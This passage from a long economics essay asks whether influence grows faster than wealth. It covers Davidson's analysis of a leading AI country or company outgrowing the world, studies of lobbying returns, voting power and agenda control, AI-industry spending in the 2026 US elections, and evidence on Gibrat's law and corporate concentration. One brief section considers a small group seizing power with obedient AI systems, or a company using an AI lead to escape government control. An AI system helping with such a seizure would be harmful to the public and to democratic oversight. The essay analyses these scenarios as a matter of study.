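Davidson finds technological diffusion the most convincing objection, because others can copy technologies that the leader had to discover. Japan and China grew rapidly in the twentieth century partly by adopting techniques that richer countries had already developed. Copying has also been quick in AI. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, with a graph showing that results improved when the model used more computing power to answer. Davidson thinks publishing the graph was enough to make similar models much easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek built on American training methods for its own reasoning model, R1.

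A leading country could try to guard its technology, but its companies would want to sell it. Suppose an American company sells an advanced robot to a German one. Both gain from the sale, but other German companies can take the robot apart and learn from it. The seller has no reason to consider this, because it reduces America's future share of world output, not the seller's profits. To prevent this, the American government would have to ban many profitable sales, which would make the country poorer at first.

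American AI would also be more useful in combination with foreign resources, since most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States. Davidson expects American AI systems to instruct workers in existing factories in places such as Germany. New machines would then start out spread across the world and build more machines in the same places. If several American companies competed to provide the AI, the German factory owners might keep most of the gains, but a single provider could charge a monopoly price and keep most of them itself.

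How much protection diffusion gives depends on how fast it is relative to growth. Suppose followers are always four months behind, which is roughly the recent gap between open-weight and closed models. If output doubles every 30 years, the leader's output is less than 1% higher than the followers'. If it doubles every year, the leader is 26% ahead, and if it doubles every month, the leader's output is 16 times as large.

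AI might also change how long copying takes. If only the leader had very capable AI, foreign engineers might still need months to understand a product, and it could be obsolete by the time they had copied it. If other countries could rent or build AI of similar quality, copying might speed up about as much as invention. Leaks would probably become rarer once few people knew the important secrets, but rivals could still learn a lot from products on sale.

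Davidson sees two main ways a country might try to block diffusion. A small group could seize power with the help of obedient AI systems and then restrict trade to increase the country's dominance. Or the United States and its allies could try to outgrow authoritarian countries by extending existing limits on AI chip exports. He thinks the second is more likely, and notes that a bloc led by China could do the same if China were ahead.

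### When the winners divide again

Davidson imagines 100 people who each control 1% of the world's output. If 51 of them form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc, since any of them could be among the next to lose.

They might join anyway because they accept the risk, or because AI gives them a reliable way to commit to staying together. Davidson is more persuaded by two other replies. A shared ideology, such as support for democracy, may unite a bloc against outsiders without giving any part of it a similar reason to leave. A single country also has a government that can stop half of its economy from breaking away. However, even if the country stays united, the government or whoever controls it could be the group that leaves the other citizens behind.

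### How likely is it?

Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a well-coordinated effort to prevent diffusion. He is unsure whether any country would make that effort, and whether diffusion would stop the United States, or a bloc it led, from producing more than 90% of world output.

Once the leader reached the limits of technology and stopped growing, others could catch up. Davidson thinks the leader could prevent this by claiming resources in space while it was still ahead, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. If a country with 90% of world output claimed 90% of the solar system, it would make a temporary lead permanent. Its share would grow only if arriving first let it claim more than 90%, and Davidson leaves open whether it would.

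He sets military action aside, but it could matter a great deal. Rivals that saw themselves falling behind might attack before the gap became too large. A country can also have far more influence than its output suggests. North Korea's economy is tiny, but its nuclear weapons give much larger countries a strong reason not to attack it. An economic leader with advanced enough technology might eventually find a defence against such weapons, but until then its dominance would not give it complete control.

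Davidson thinks it unlikely but surprisingly plausible that a single company could outgrow the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI. It might gain a temporary lead by automating its own research, then extend that lead by buying most of the world's AI chips. A company can coordinate its decisions more easily than a country can, and can more easily refuse sales that would help its rivals catch up.

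The company would then need more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories, machines and buildings. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of this, far too much for any company to buy. Suppose the company acquires $1 trillion of it and has nine months before another company matches its AI. If its machines can build copies of themselves and double in number every month, it ends up with $512 trillion. If they double only once a year, which was Davidson's estimate for the period just after AGI, it ends up with less than $2 trillion.

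Davidson later revised his view of which period matters and now finds a fast enough doubling time more plausible, because the company might have much better AI than the first AGI by the time it began building. The company would still have to hold off its government for months while gaining industrial power that it could turn into military power. The government would have strong reasons to act early, while it still controlled the police, the courts and the army.

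## Does political influence grow faster than the money spent on it?

A company with great economic power still has to obey the law unless it can change it, and many much smaller companies already try to change it. In the United States, firms can pay lobbyists to argue their case to politicians and officials, and both firms and their executives can put money into elections. If large firms get more influence over policy per dollar than small ones, political influence will be even more unequal than wealth.

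### Lobbying and the size of the firm

A firm that starts lobbying has to hire suitable people, teach them about its business, and identify its allies and opponents. These costs depend little on the firm's size, but the gain from a favourable policy usually grows with it. Suppose lobbying costs $200,000 and adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a tax cut worth 1% of a firm's profits. Lobbying is then worthwhile for a firm with profits of $1 billion, which can expect to gain $1 million, but not for one with profits of $10 million, which can expect to gain only $10,000.

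The small firm may lose nothing by not lobbying. If the tax cut applies to every firm, it gets the same 1% while the large firm pays for the lobbying. But the small firm can suffer when the two want different things. For example, the large firm might support a safety rule that costs every firm $1 million to follow, because this would take 0.1% of its own profits and 10% of the small firm's.

Kerr, Lincoln and Mishra (2013), in *The Dynamics of Firm Lobbying*, followed 3,260 publicly traded American companies from 1998 to 2006. Only 10% lobbied in any of those years, and these sold about four times as much as the rest. A firm that lobbied in one year had a 92% chance of lobbying in the next. In a typical year, 96% of lobbying spending came from firms that had also lobbied the year before.

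After allowing for size and other characteristics, Kerr and colleagues found that lobbying in one year made a firm more likely to lobby in the next, by 65 percentage points in one estimate and 44 in another. This persistence therefore does not seem to be explained only by large firms staying large.

They also studied a change in the H-1B visa, which lets American companies hire skilled foreign workers temporarily. In 2004 the annual limit fell from 195,000 visas to 65,000 because a temporary increase expired on a date Congress had set years earlier. Among 171 companies with many patents, the share that lobbied on skilled immigration doubled from 6% in 2003 to 12% in 2004. All the companies that lobbied on it in 2004 had lobbied on some issue in 2003. In the larger sample, only Nike took up the issue between 2004 and 2006 without having lobbied on anything in the previous three years. Companies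 that had never lobbied stayed out even if they relied heavily on the visas, which is good evidence that starting to lobby is expensive.

Once a firm has started lobbying, its size matters less. Among firms that lobbied, the correlation between sales and lobbying expenditure was only 0.28. In an earlier version of the paper, Kerr, Lincoln and Mishra (2011) add that these firms responded to the visa change according to how much the issue mattered to their business, not how much they had lobbied before. The cost of entry is also low compared with that of a chip factory. The median lobbying firm spent $164,000 a year, and new entrants typically began with about $74,000. That could deter a small business, but not a holder of even a thousandth of the world's wealth.

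### What does a dollar of lobbying return?

The best-known estimate of the return on lobbying comes from a tax holiday that Congress passed in 2004, which let companies bring foreign profits back to the United States at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of the usual 35%. Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, in *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures*, found that firms lobbying for this provision saved more than $220 for every $1 they spent. According to *22,000%*, a Tax Research UK blog post quoting a Kansas City news site, 93 firms spent a total of $283 million and together saved more than $62 billion.

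According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do firms lobby?* (2009), firms that spent more than $1 million on lobbying had a return of 24,300%, compared with 22,000% for the whole group. That is only about a tenth more per dollar, and the reason may be that big firms had more foreign profits to bring home. Returns to scale therefore look close to constant for firms that had already paid to start lobbying.

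The $220 figure is an average, so it doesn't show what any particular dollar achieved. Chen, Gunny and Ramanna (2014), in *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004*, tried to separate the effect of lobbying from other differences between firms. They looked at the member of Congress to whom each firm had historically given the most money. If that member was conservative, the firm should have needed to lobby less for a tax cut, because conservatives tend to favour tax cuts anyway. If the member's ideology has no other connection with the firm's foreign profits, then the differences in lobbying that result from ideology can be used to estimate the effect of lobbying. They estimated that an extra $1 million of lobbying by the median firm was associated with about $32 million in tax savings.

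Chen and colleagues consider this an upper bound, since firms may also have lobbied for the holiday in earlier years. The method also assumes that the ally's ideology is unrelated to a firm's foreign profits. That may not hold, because oil and software companies may favour different politicians and also have different amounts of money abroad. And every company with foreign profits could use the holiday, including those that never lobbied for it, so a single firm might have saved just as much if it had spent nothing.

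Researchers also chose this case after it had succeeded. If only one in ten such campaigns succeeds and they all cost the same, a return of $32 on the successful one is an average return of $3.20. Stephen Mazza, one of the researchers behind the $220 figure, told The Christian Science Monitor that nobody knows whether it is typical, because the benefit of lobbying is usually impossible to estimate.

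Chirinko and Wilson, in *Can Lower Tax Rates Be Bought?*, used data from 48 American states and found that $1 of business campaign contributions was worth about $6.65 in lower state corporate taxes. Richter, Samphantharak and Timmons (2009), in *Lobbying and Taxes*, studied all American firms with public accounts and found that those that lobbied more in one year paid a lower tax rate in the next. They estimate that a 1% increase in lobbying lowers the average lobbying firm's rate by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points. This cannot hold for large changes, since a 10% increase would then cut the rate by 5 to 16 points. Some of the lobbying may also be a result of firms already expecting a tax break.

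### Why do companies spend so little?

If lobbying and contributions are such good investments, companies ought to spend far more on them. Gordon Tullock raised this puzzle in 1972, and Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder took it up in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003). Candidates, parties and interest groups spent about $3 billion on the national elections of 2000, when the federal government was spending nearly $2 trillion a year. Most corporate committees gave candidates much less than the law allowed, which would make no sense if each extra dollar brought back many more.

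Ansolabehere and his co-authors also reviewed about 40 studies of campaign contributions and votes in Congress. In roughly three-quarters of these, contributions had no statistically significant effect or appeared to reduce support for the donors' position. The researchers conclude that individuals, who gave most of the campaign money, did so mainly because they enjoy taking part in politics, much as they might give to a charity.

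Their evidence is strongest for contributions. Kerr and colleagues report that lobbying expenditure is nine times as large as contributions, so companies may give little to candidates because they prefer to lobby. But this doesn't explain why companies also spend little on lobbying. Firms that lobbied in Kerr and colleagues' data spent an average of just $475,000 a year.

The first dollars may achieve much more than later ones. Suppose a company's first $100,000 pays for a lobbyist who finds a costly mistake in a bill and gets it corrected, which saves the company $3 million. If a second $100,000 achieves nothing, the average return on the $200,000 is still $15 per dollar, but the company has no reason to spend more. A company with a hundred times as much money would gain little by spending the extra money on the same bill.

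In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues found that the side with more money, staff or political connections won only slightly more often than the other. They randomly chose 98 issues that lobbyists were working on in Washington, interviewed more than 300 people, and followed the issues for about four years. Policy did not change on about six in ten of the issues, so whoever defended existing policy usually won.

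One reason is that the opposing sides were often fairly equal. A large company that wanted a change might have a small charity as an ally and another large company as an opponent. The skilled-visa campaign also shows how much depends on circumstances. Congress had previously tripled the original limit, with only one senator voting against. After 2004, the same industry won just 20,000 extra visas before its cause became part of a wider dispute about immigration.

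This is the best evidence that money doesn't automatically buy new policies, but it is weaker evidence about money's influence on policies already in force. As Baumgartner and his colleagues point out, if wealthy interests got the policies they wanted decades ago, they now only need to prevent change, and a study of recent changes would miss most of their influence.

### Whose preferences become policy?

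Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied political influence without measuring spending. For *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), they collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a particular policy change. For each question, they estimated the views of people at the middle and at the 90th percentile of income, recorded the positions of major interest groups, and checked whether the government made the change within four years.

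Gilens and Page found that the government adopted about 18% of the changes that only a fifth of the well-off favoured, and about 45% of those that four-fifths favoured. Interest groups also had a substantial effect. Once Gilens and Page accounted for the well-off and interest groups, the views of people with middle incomes had almost no effect.

Critics pointed out that the two income groups usually want the same thing. Peter Enns argued in 2015 that people with middle incomes therefore get most of what they want, whether or not politicians listen to them. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found in 2017 that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 questions. The well-off got their way on 53% of these, and people with middle incomes on 47%. Gilens and Page stand by their result. Counting majorities ignores how far apart the groups were, but a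 statistical model also has trouble separating the effects of opinions that nearly always move together.

Even the original result would not show that influence grows faster than wealth. The richest tenth of American households own roughly two-thirds of the country's household wealth. If they also had two-thirds of the influence over policy, their influence would be proportional to their wealth, though very unequal by the standard of one person, one vote.

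### Voting power

In elections and company meetings, influence can be out of proportion to votes even if nobody spends any money. When two holders split 100 votes, the larger wins every majority vote, whether it has 51 votes or 90.

Suppose three holders have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a proposal needs at least 51. John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, proposed in 1965 that a voter's power depends on how often a winning coalition would lose without that voter. There are three winning coalitions here.

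| Winning coalition | Votes | Members it would lose without |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 49 | 99 | Both |
| 50 and 1 | 51 | Both |
| 50, 49 and 1 | 100 | Only the holder of 50 |

The holder of 50 is essential three times, and each of the others once. Dividing by the total of five gives Banzhaf power of 60% for the holder of 50 and 20% for each of the others. The holder of 1 has as much power as the holder of 49, because either can give the largest holder a majority.

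Banzhaf criticised the county board of Nassau, New York, among other bodies. In 1964 its six members had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes, and a proposal needed 58 to pass. Any two of the three largest members could pass it, but a coalition with only one of them could not, because it had at most 56 votes (31 + 21 + 2 + 2). The member for the town with 21 votes, about 18% of the total, could therefore never change a result.

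Banzhaf's measure treats every coalition as equally likely, but some real coalitions are much likelier than others. If the holders of 50 and 49 votes are old allies, the holder of 1 vote will rarely affect the result. Small parties in evenly divided parliaments sometimes have much more influence than their share of seats, but they can lose it all when one seat changes hands.

### Who chooses the proposals?

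Voters can only choose between the options in front of them. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed in 1978 how much this can help whoever chooses the options. Suppose a school board wants the largest budget it can get, and the typical voter wants $10 million. The board makes one proposal, and if the voters reject it, the budget is $6 million. The typical voter dislikes $14 million as much as $6 million, since both are $4 million from the ideal. The board can therefore propose just under $14 million and win.

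A worse fallback makes the board stronger. If the budget after a rejection were $2 million, the board could get nearly $18 million. It needs only the sole right to make proposals, and no money. If anyone else could propose an alternative, a budget of $10 million would defeat both of these budgets.

A series of votes can take a group even further from where it started. Suppose three legislators divide 100 units of money by majority vote, and each always votes for whichever option gives them more at that moment. Legislator A controls the agenda.

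| Proposal | A | B | C | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 45 | 45 | – |
| First vote | 54 | 46 | 0 | A and B |
| Second vote | 99 | 0 | 1 | A and C |

Two votes raise A's share from 10% to 99%. Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that this is a general problem. When a decision involves at least two separate questions, majority voting can almost always lead from any outcome to any other if someone picks the right sequence of proposals and the voters don't look ahead.

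Legislators often look ahead. If B foresees the second vote, B rejects the first proposal, and A still has 10. Committees, fixed procedures and party discipline also limit these manoeuvres. But a narrow majority can often give one side control of the agenda. The party with 218 of the 435 seats in the US House of Representatives can normally elect the Speaker and decide which bills come to a vote, so the last few seats it needs to reach 218 can be worth far more than the others.

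### Writing the rules

Christiano acknowledges that others may be unable to copy some parliamentary manoeuvres, and the filibuster in the US Senate is a good example. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, so 41 can block a bill but can't pass one. A minority that likes the existing law can use this rule to get everything it wants, but an equally large minority that wants a new law can't copy the strategy, even if it understands it perfectly.

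Such rules can also preserve a temporary advantage. A party that holds 60 Senate seats for one year can pass a law that its opponents may need 60 seats to repeal, even if they have a majority for the next ten years. Similarly, if a firm is influential when a government writes its first rules for an industry, competitors may have to follow a standard designed around that firm's products long after its influence has faded.

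The advantage is greatest when the rules determine who will make the next rules. After winning control of Wisconsin in 2010, Republicans redrew its electoral districts. In 2018 their candidates won 63 of the State Assembly's 99 seats with about 45% of the vote. Uncontested seats distort the vote count, and Democrats' concentration in cities would have cost them some seats under most maps, but the gap was too large for these factors to explain fully. The advantage lasted until a court ordered new districts for the 2024 election.

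### AI companies in the 2026 elections

Two networks with money from the AI industry competed to influence the US congressional elections of November 2026, mainly through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wanted light national regulation of AI. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that it had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wanted stricter regulation, and its main group raised $80 million, half of it from the AI company Anthropic.

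NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the results, with two of Leading the Future's races still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates who won | 41 | 10 |

A group's success rate is a poor measure of what its money achieved, because a group that wants allies in Congress has good reason to support likely winners. Leading the Future had a success rate of 85%, compared with 59% for Public First, but many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and would probably have won without its support.

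The most expensive direct fight was over Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI regulation law and was running in a Democratic primary. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, yet he lost. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham in South Carolina. She lost, though Donald Trump had won the state by 18 points two years earlier. Elon Musk spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, where they lost nearly all the statewide races.

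These defeats don't prove that the money had no effect, because the candidates might have lost by more without it. Democrats did well across the country, and two-thirds of voters told an exit poll that AI would do more harm than good. Money probably has more effect in primaries, where fewer people vote and many candidates are unknown. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that Leading the Future concentrated on primaries for this reason. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept which found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending went to contested races in the general election. But winning a primary achieves little if the candidate then loses the general election. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* describes how Laurie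 Buckhout won a crowded Republican primary in North Carolina with the network's help, but she lost in November.

Even a candidate who wins may not do what the donors want. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the election for governor of Florida and endorsed state AI regulations that its funders oppose. Spending can also provoke resistance. After the campaign against Bores, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman abandoned plans to donate another $25 million.

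Leading the Future's spokesman noted after the election that AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate. This helps the industry block strict federal rules with a minority of senators. But the network wants a single national framework to replace differing state laws, and that needs 60 votes too. If Congress passes nothing, the state laws remain.

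## Do large firms and cities grow faster than small ones?

If fixed costs, networks and lobbying all favour large firms, large firms should grow faster than small ones, unless something offsets these advantages. In 1931 the French engineer Robert Gibrat proposed what is now called Gibrat's law, the hypothesis that a firm's or city's expected growth rate does not depend on its size. Economists have tested it many times.

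### Growth without an advantage of scale

Gabaix, in *Zipf's Law for Cities* (1999), gives a formal definition. Let *S*ₜ be the size of a firm or city in year *t*, and let *g*ₜ₊₁ be the factor by which it grows over the next year:

*S*ₜ₊₁ = *g*ₜ₊₁ × *S*ₜ

Gibrat's law holds if the probability distribution of growth, *g*ₜ₊₁, does not depend on size, *S*ₜ. Large and small firms then have the same average growth and the same chance of a very good or very bad year. Growth can still depend on other things, such as a city's main industry, as long as knowing size alone does not help predict growth.

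Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition:

log *S*ₜ = log *S*₀ + log *g*₁ + log *g*₂ + … + log *g*ₜ

Log size is therefore a starting value plus a sum of random shocks. If the shocks are independent, their sum approaches a normal distribution, so size approaches a lognormal distribution, in which most firms are small and a few are very large.

The sum varies more across firms as the years pass. If the yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 20%, the standard deviation of log size after *t* years is 0.2 × √*t*. The table shows this for a large number of firms that all start at the same size.

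| Years | Standard deviation of log size | Share of the total held by the largest 1% | Size of the typical (median) firm, if the average is 1 | Firms below the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 9% | 0.61 | 69% |
| 100 | 2 | 37% | 0.14 | 84% |
| 225 | 3 | 75% | 0.01 | 93% |

Nobody in this example has an advantage of scale, and the largest 1% became the largest by luck, so high concentration is not evidence of increasing returns.

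The typical firm shrinks compared with the average because gains and losses multiply. Suppose a firm's share of the total is equally likely to rise or fall by 20% each year. The average change is zero, but a rise followed by a fall leaves the firm with 1.2 × 0.8, or 96%, of its original share.

Under Gibrat's law, a holder keeps its share on average but will probably lose most of it. After 100 years, half of the firms have less than 14% of their original share. A holder can make its outcome more certain by spreading its resources. If it owned 1,000 equal firms whose luck was independent, it would typically end the 100 years within about 25% of its proportional share.

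### How a lower limit produces Zipf's law

The spread of a lognormal distribution produced in this way grows without limit, so most cities would eventually be tiny compared with the average. Gabaix found a more stable pattern in the 135 largest American metropolitan areas of 1991, which closely fit Zipf's law. Under this law, the number of cities larger than *S* is proportional to 1/*S*, so half as many cities have more than 2 million people as have more than 1 million, and a tenth as many have more than 10 million.

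Gabaix showed that Gibrat's law leads to Zipf's law if something stops cities from becoming too small. In an example based on his, every city either doubles, with probability 1/3, or halves, with probability 2/3. A city's expected size stays the same, since 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1. The example also has a minimum size of 1 unit, so a city of that size stays as it is when it would otherwise have halved.

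In a simple example, there are 1,200 cities of size 1, 600 of size 2, 300 of size 4, and so on. In the next period, 400 cities of size 1 double and 200 cities of size 4 halve, and these 600 replace the old cities of size 2. 400 of those old cities halve and join the 800 that stayed at size 1, which makes 1,200 again. Individual cities keep changing size, but there are always half as many cities at each size as at the size below, as Zipf's law requires.

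In Gabaix's continuous version, the number of cities larger than *S* is proportional to 1/*S*^ζ, where

ζ = 1/(1 − *m*)

and *m* is the lower limit divided by the average size. A very low limit gives a ζ close to 1, which is Zipf's law. It follows from this formula that the largest 1% of cities hold 0.01^*m* of the total. They hold 95% if the limit is 1% of the average size, 63% if it is 10%, and 10% if it is half. A lower limit therefore stops concentration from rising forever, but only a high one keeps it low. The cities above the limit in effect pay for it, because they grow slightly more slowly than the average.

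The economist Robert Axtell found in 2001 that American firms fit Zipf's law too. He used 1997 census data on more than 5 million firms, measured their size by number of employees, and estimated ζ at about 1.06. Gibrat's law predicts this pattern if new firms replace those that close and so stop the smallest from shrinking to nothing. But *Emergent Cities* (2020) notes that models of random growth generate Zipf's law without explaining why cities grow as they do. Other processes could produce the same pattern, so researchers have to follow individual firms over time to learn whether large ones grow faster.

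### The problem of firms that close

Small firms close more often than large ones, so the answer can depend on how researchers count closures. Suppose that 10% of small firms close in a year and the rest grow by 15%, while 1% of large firms close and the rest grow by 4%. Among the survivors, small firms grow 11 percentage points faster. If researchers count a closure as growth of −100%, small firms as a group grow by 3.5% and large ones by 3.0%.

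In 1962 Edwin Mansfield tested Gibrat's law both with and without the firms that closed. He followed almost all the firms in the American steel, oil-refining and tyre industries over periods of about ten years between 1916 and 1957. *Gibrat's Law*, a review of about 60 tests by Santarelli, Klomp and Thurik, reports that he rejected the law in seven cases out of ten when he counted closures and in four out of ten when he looked only at survivors. Mansfield compared whole distributions of growth rates, so small firms' greater risk of closing could count against the law even where average growth was similar.

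The best-known evidence against the law comes from the 1980s. Evans (1987), in *The Relationship between Firm Growth, Size, and Age*, studied firms in 100 American manufacturing industries. Santarelli and colleagues report that his sample had 42,339 firms, and that about a third of the young ones and 15% of the old ones closed between 1976 and 1980. Growth fell with size in 89% of the industries. A sample of survivors overstates how fast small firms grow if slow-growing small firms are the most likely to close. Evans corrected for this statistically and still found that growth fell with size, though the effect weakened as firms got larger.

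Bronwyn Hall published similar findings on publicly traded American manufacturers in the same year. She weakly rejected Gibrat's law for the smaller firms in her sample and accepted it for the larger ones. In studies that include very small firms, small American firms that stay in business can grow as much as 20 percentage points a year faster than large ones.

Temporary changes in size exaggerate this gap. A firm that normally has 100 employees may have 80 on the day of the census. It then counts as a smaller firm and seems to grow by 25% when it returns to normal.

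Much of the remaining gap seems to be due to age. New firms usually start small, and many either grow quickly or close. In 2013 John Haltiwanger, Ron Jarmin and Javier Miranda compared firms of the same age, using census records of nearly all private American employers, and found no systematic relationship between size and growth.

### Do any tests favour large firms?

Large firms sometimes grow faster than small ones. *Size and The Growth of Firms* (1965) reports that earlier studies had supported Gibrat's law, but that large firms had grown significantly faster than small ones over the preceding decade. *Scaling behavior in economics* cites a study by Singh and Whittington in which growth in assets rose slightly with size. It also describes research in which, when closures are included, growth falls with size among single-plant firms but rises modestly with size among multi-plant firms.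 Larger multi-plant firms fail less often, which outweighs the slower growth of those that survive.

Another census study, by Zoltan Acs and Catherine Armington, may help to explain the difference. In data on about 6 million American workplaces in 1994 and 1995, large workplaces grew more slowly than small ones, but growth did not depend significantly on the size of the firm that owned them. For example, a supermarket may have no room for more customers while the chain that owns it can still open another store.

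Tests of the largest firms mostly support Gibrat's law. Herbert Simon and Charles Bonini confirmed it in 1958 for the 500 largest American industrial corporations. *Do Pareto-Zipf and Gibrat laws hold true?* finds that the growth of large European firms did not depend on their initial size, whether researchers measured size by assets, sales or employees. But the data leave out firms that shrank below a minimum size, so they miss many of the worst declines.

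Sutton's *Gibrat's Legacy* (1997) reviewed the earlier research, and Santarelli and colleagues count it among three influential surveys that found the evidence did not support Gibrat's law. They conclude that the law is neither generally valid nor systematically false. It fits the evidence best among the largest firms and in some service industries.

### What equal growth says about returns to scale

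In most tests, an established firm's growth depends little on its size. This agrees with Bain's evidence that average costs are roughly flat above the minimum efficient scale, and it counts against the idea that every large firm grows faster than its smaller rivals. But large holders could still have an advantage that these tests don't detect.

A study may be too small to detect a difference in growth between large and small firms. Suppose researchers follow 100 large firms and 100 small ones for ten years, and each firm's growth has random yearly shocks of 20%. Their estimate of the difference in yearly growth then has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, so they could easily miss a true difference of 1 point. Over a century, a 1-point difference would more than double the ratio of large firms' size to small firms' size.

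A firm can also have a lasting advantage without growing faster than its rivals. *Systematic Differences* (2017) describes a model in which firms with lower costs have larger market shares but limit their output, because selling more would lower the price. Random events then produce the pattern of growth that Gibrat's law predicts. Suppose two firms sell at a price of 100 per unit. One sells 600 units that cost it 80 each, and the other sells 300 units that cost it 90 each. If the market grows by 3% a year, both firms can grow by 3% a year forever. But the larger one earns four times the profit, which its owners can invest in something else. A test of firms' growth would not detect this advantage, even if the larger firm's owners were getting richer much faster than the smaller firm's.

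Large firms also have steadier growth, which *Scaling behavior in economics* describes as the most striking departure from Gibrat's law. Suppose a small firm and a large one have the same average growth, but the small one has yearly shocks of 40% and the large one has shocks of 10%. After ten years, the typical small firm has about 45% of the average size for small firms, because a few very successful ones raise the average. The typical large firm has about 95% of the average for large firms. Most small firms therefore grow less than the typical large firm, even though average growth is the same for both groups.

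Luck alone cannot explain the most successful firms. With random yearly shocks of 20%, a firm has practically no chance of growing a thousandfold relative to the average in 30 years. Amazon had 158 employees at the end of 1996 and now has about 1.5 million. Petr Sedláček, Vincent Sterk and Benjamin Pugsley estimated in 2021, from American census data, that most of the differences in how new firms grow come from differences present at the start. Such differences, for example a better product or a more ambitious founder, need not depend on size, so the finding is compatible with constant returns to scale. They also mean that a small holder may be unable to copy a firm's success even with the same resources.

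### Cities

Cities rarely disappear, so researchers can mostly ignore closures. Gabaix cites studies that found cities of different sizes grew at the same average rate in the United States after the Second World War, and in France and Japan in the twentieth century. In a 2003 paper on American metropolitan areas from 1900 to 1990, Yannis Ioannides and Henry Overman found that growth rates varied somewhat with size, but judged that Gibrat's law held.

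Most of these studies covered only fairly large cities. Jan Eeckhout included all 25,359 places in the 2000 US census, from tiny villages to New York. He reported in 2004 that their sizes followed a lognormal distribution and that their growth during the 1990s did not depend on their size. Moshe Levy objected in 2009 that the largest 0.6% of places, which have more than 23% of the population, are much too large for a lognormal distribution and fit a power law like Zipf's instead. Eeckhout replied that these are only about 150 places, and that chance could produce such a difference among so few.

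The dispute is about the shape of the distribution at a single date, which doesn't directly show whether the largest cities grow faster. The answer also depends on what counts as a city. The census treats many suburbs as separate places, but a metropolitan area includes them. People often move from a city to its suburbs, which reduces the city's population but not the metropolitan area's.

Newer research finds more exceptions. Klaus Desmet and Jordan Rappaport studied two centuries of American settlement and found in 2017 that, among small places, the smallest grew fastest during the nineteenth century. Among medium-sized and large places, the larger ones began to grow moderately faster late in that century, and this gap later narrowed but never closed. Juan Pablo Chauvin, Edward Glaeser and two colleagues found in the same year that Gibrat's law held about as well in Brazil as in the United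 States, but that China and India looked quite different. In 2020 Vincent Verbavatz and Marc Barthelemy used data from four countries to argue that rare but large waves of migration shape city growth. Such waves can change a city's rank much more suddenly than the small, regular shocks in Gabaix's model.

Cities can have increasing returns even if large and small ones grow at the same rate. Economists estimate that doubling a city's population raises productivity by roughly 3% to 8%, since firms have more workers and suppliers to choose from. But larger cities also have higher rents and longer commutes. If wages are 5% higher in a larger city but the higher cost of living cancels the gain, newcomers are no better off there, so the city need not grow any faster. Landowners may still profit from the higher rents. A city's population growth therefore shows how attractive it is to people who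 might move there, and is a poor measure of its returns to scale.

Rose, in *Cities and Countries*, finds that Gibrat's law and Zipf's law also hold for the populations of countries. He calls this a riddle, because theories about cities do not obviously apply to countries. The finding is weak evidence about influence, since a country's population can grow quickly while its share of the world's output falls.

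### Has concentration increased?

Besides comparing growth rates, we can look for an advantage of scale by checking whether the largest firms have gained a larger share of the economy. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2023) studied American firms in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, using census data going back to 1982. They argue that globalisation and new technology can shift sales towards the most productive firms in each industry, or "superstar firms". In the average manufacturing industry, the four largest firms increased their share of sales from 38% in 1982 to 43% in 2012. In retail, the share doubled from 15% to 30%.

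In this theory, as in Rosen's explanation of superstar singers, customers find it easier to choose the best supplier, so a firm with a small advantage in quality can now win a larger share of the market than before. Such firms are large because they are productive, and their size need not make them more productive, so their success does not prove that there are increasing returns.

Corporate concentration in the United States was rising long before 1982. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) uses tax statistics from 1918 to 2018. The largest 1% of corporations held 70% of all corporate assets in 1931 and 97% in 2018, and their share of sales rose from 60% in 1959 to 80% in 2018. The table gives the share of assets held by the largest 1%, averaged over each decade.

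| Sector | 1930s | 1970s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
| All corporations | 72% | 85% | 97% |
| Manufacturing | 67% | 85% | 95% |
| Mining | 54% | 78% | 93% |
| Services | 46% | 57% | 87% |
| Retail and wholesale | 49% | 54% | 86% |
| Agriculture | 33% | 31% | 47% |

The number of corporations grew from 463,000 in 1930 to 5.8 million in 2010, so the largest 1% grew from about 4,600 companies to 58,000. Adding many tiny companies can raise the share of the top 1% even if nothing else changes. Kwon and colleagues therefore also compared the top 1% with the top 10%, a comparison that small companies hardly affect, and found a similar rise. In other records, the 100 largest manufacturers increased their share of manufacturing assets from around 20% in 1909 to more than 50% in the 1970s.

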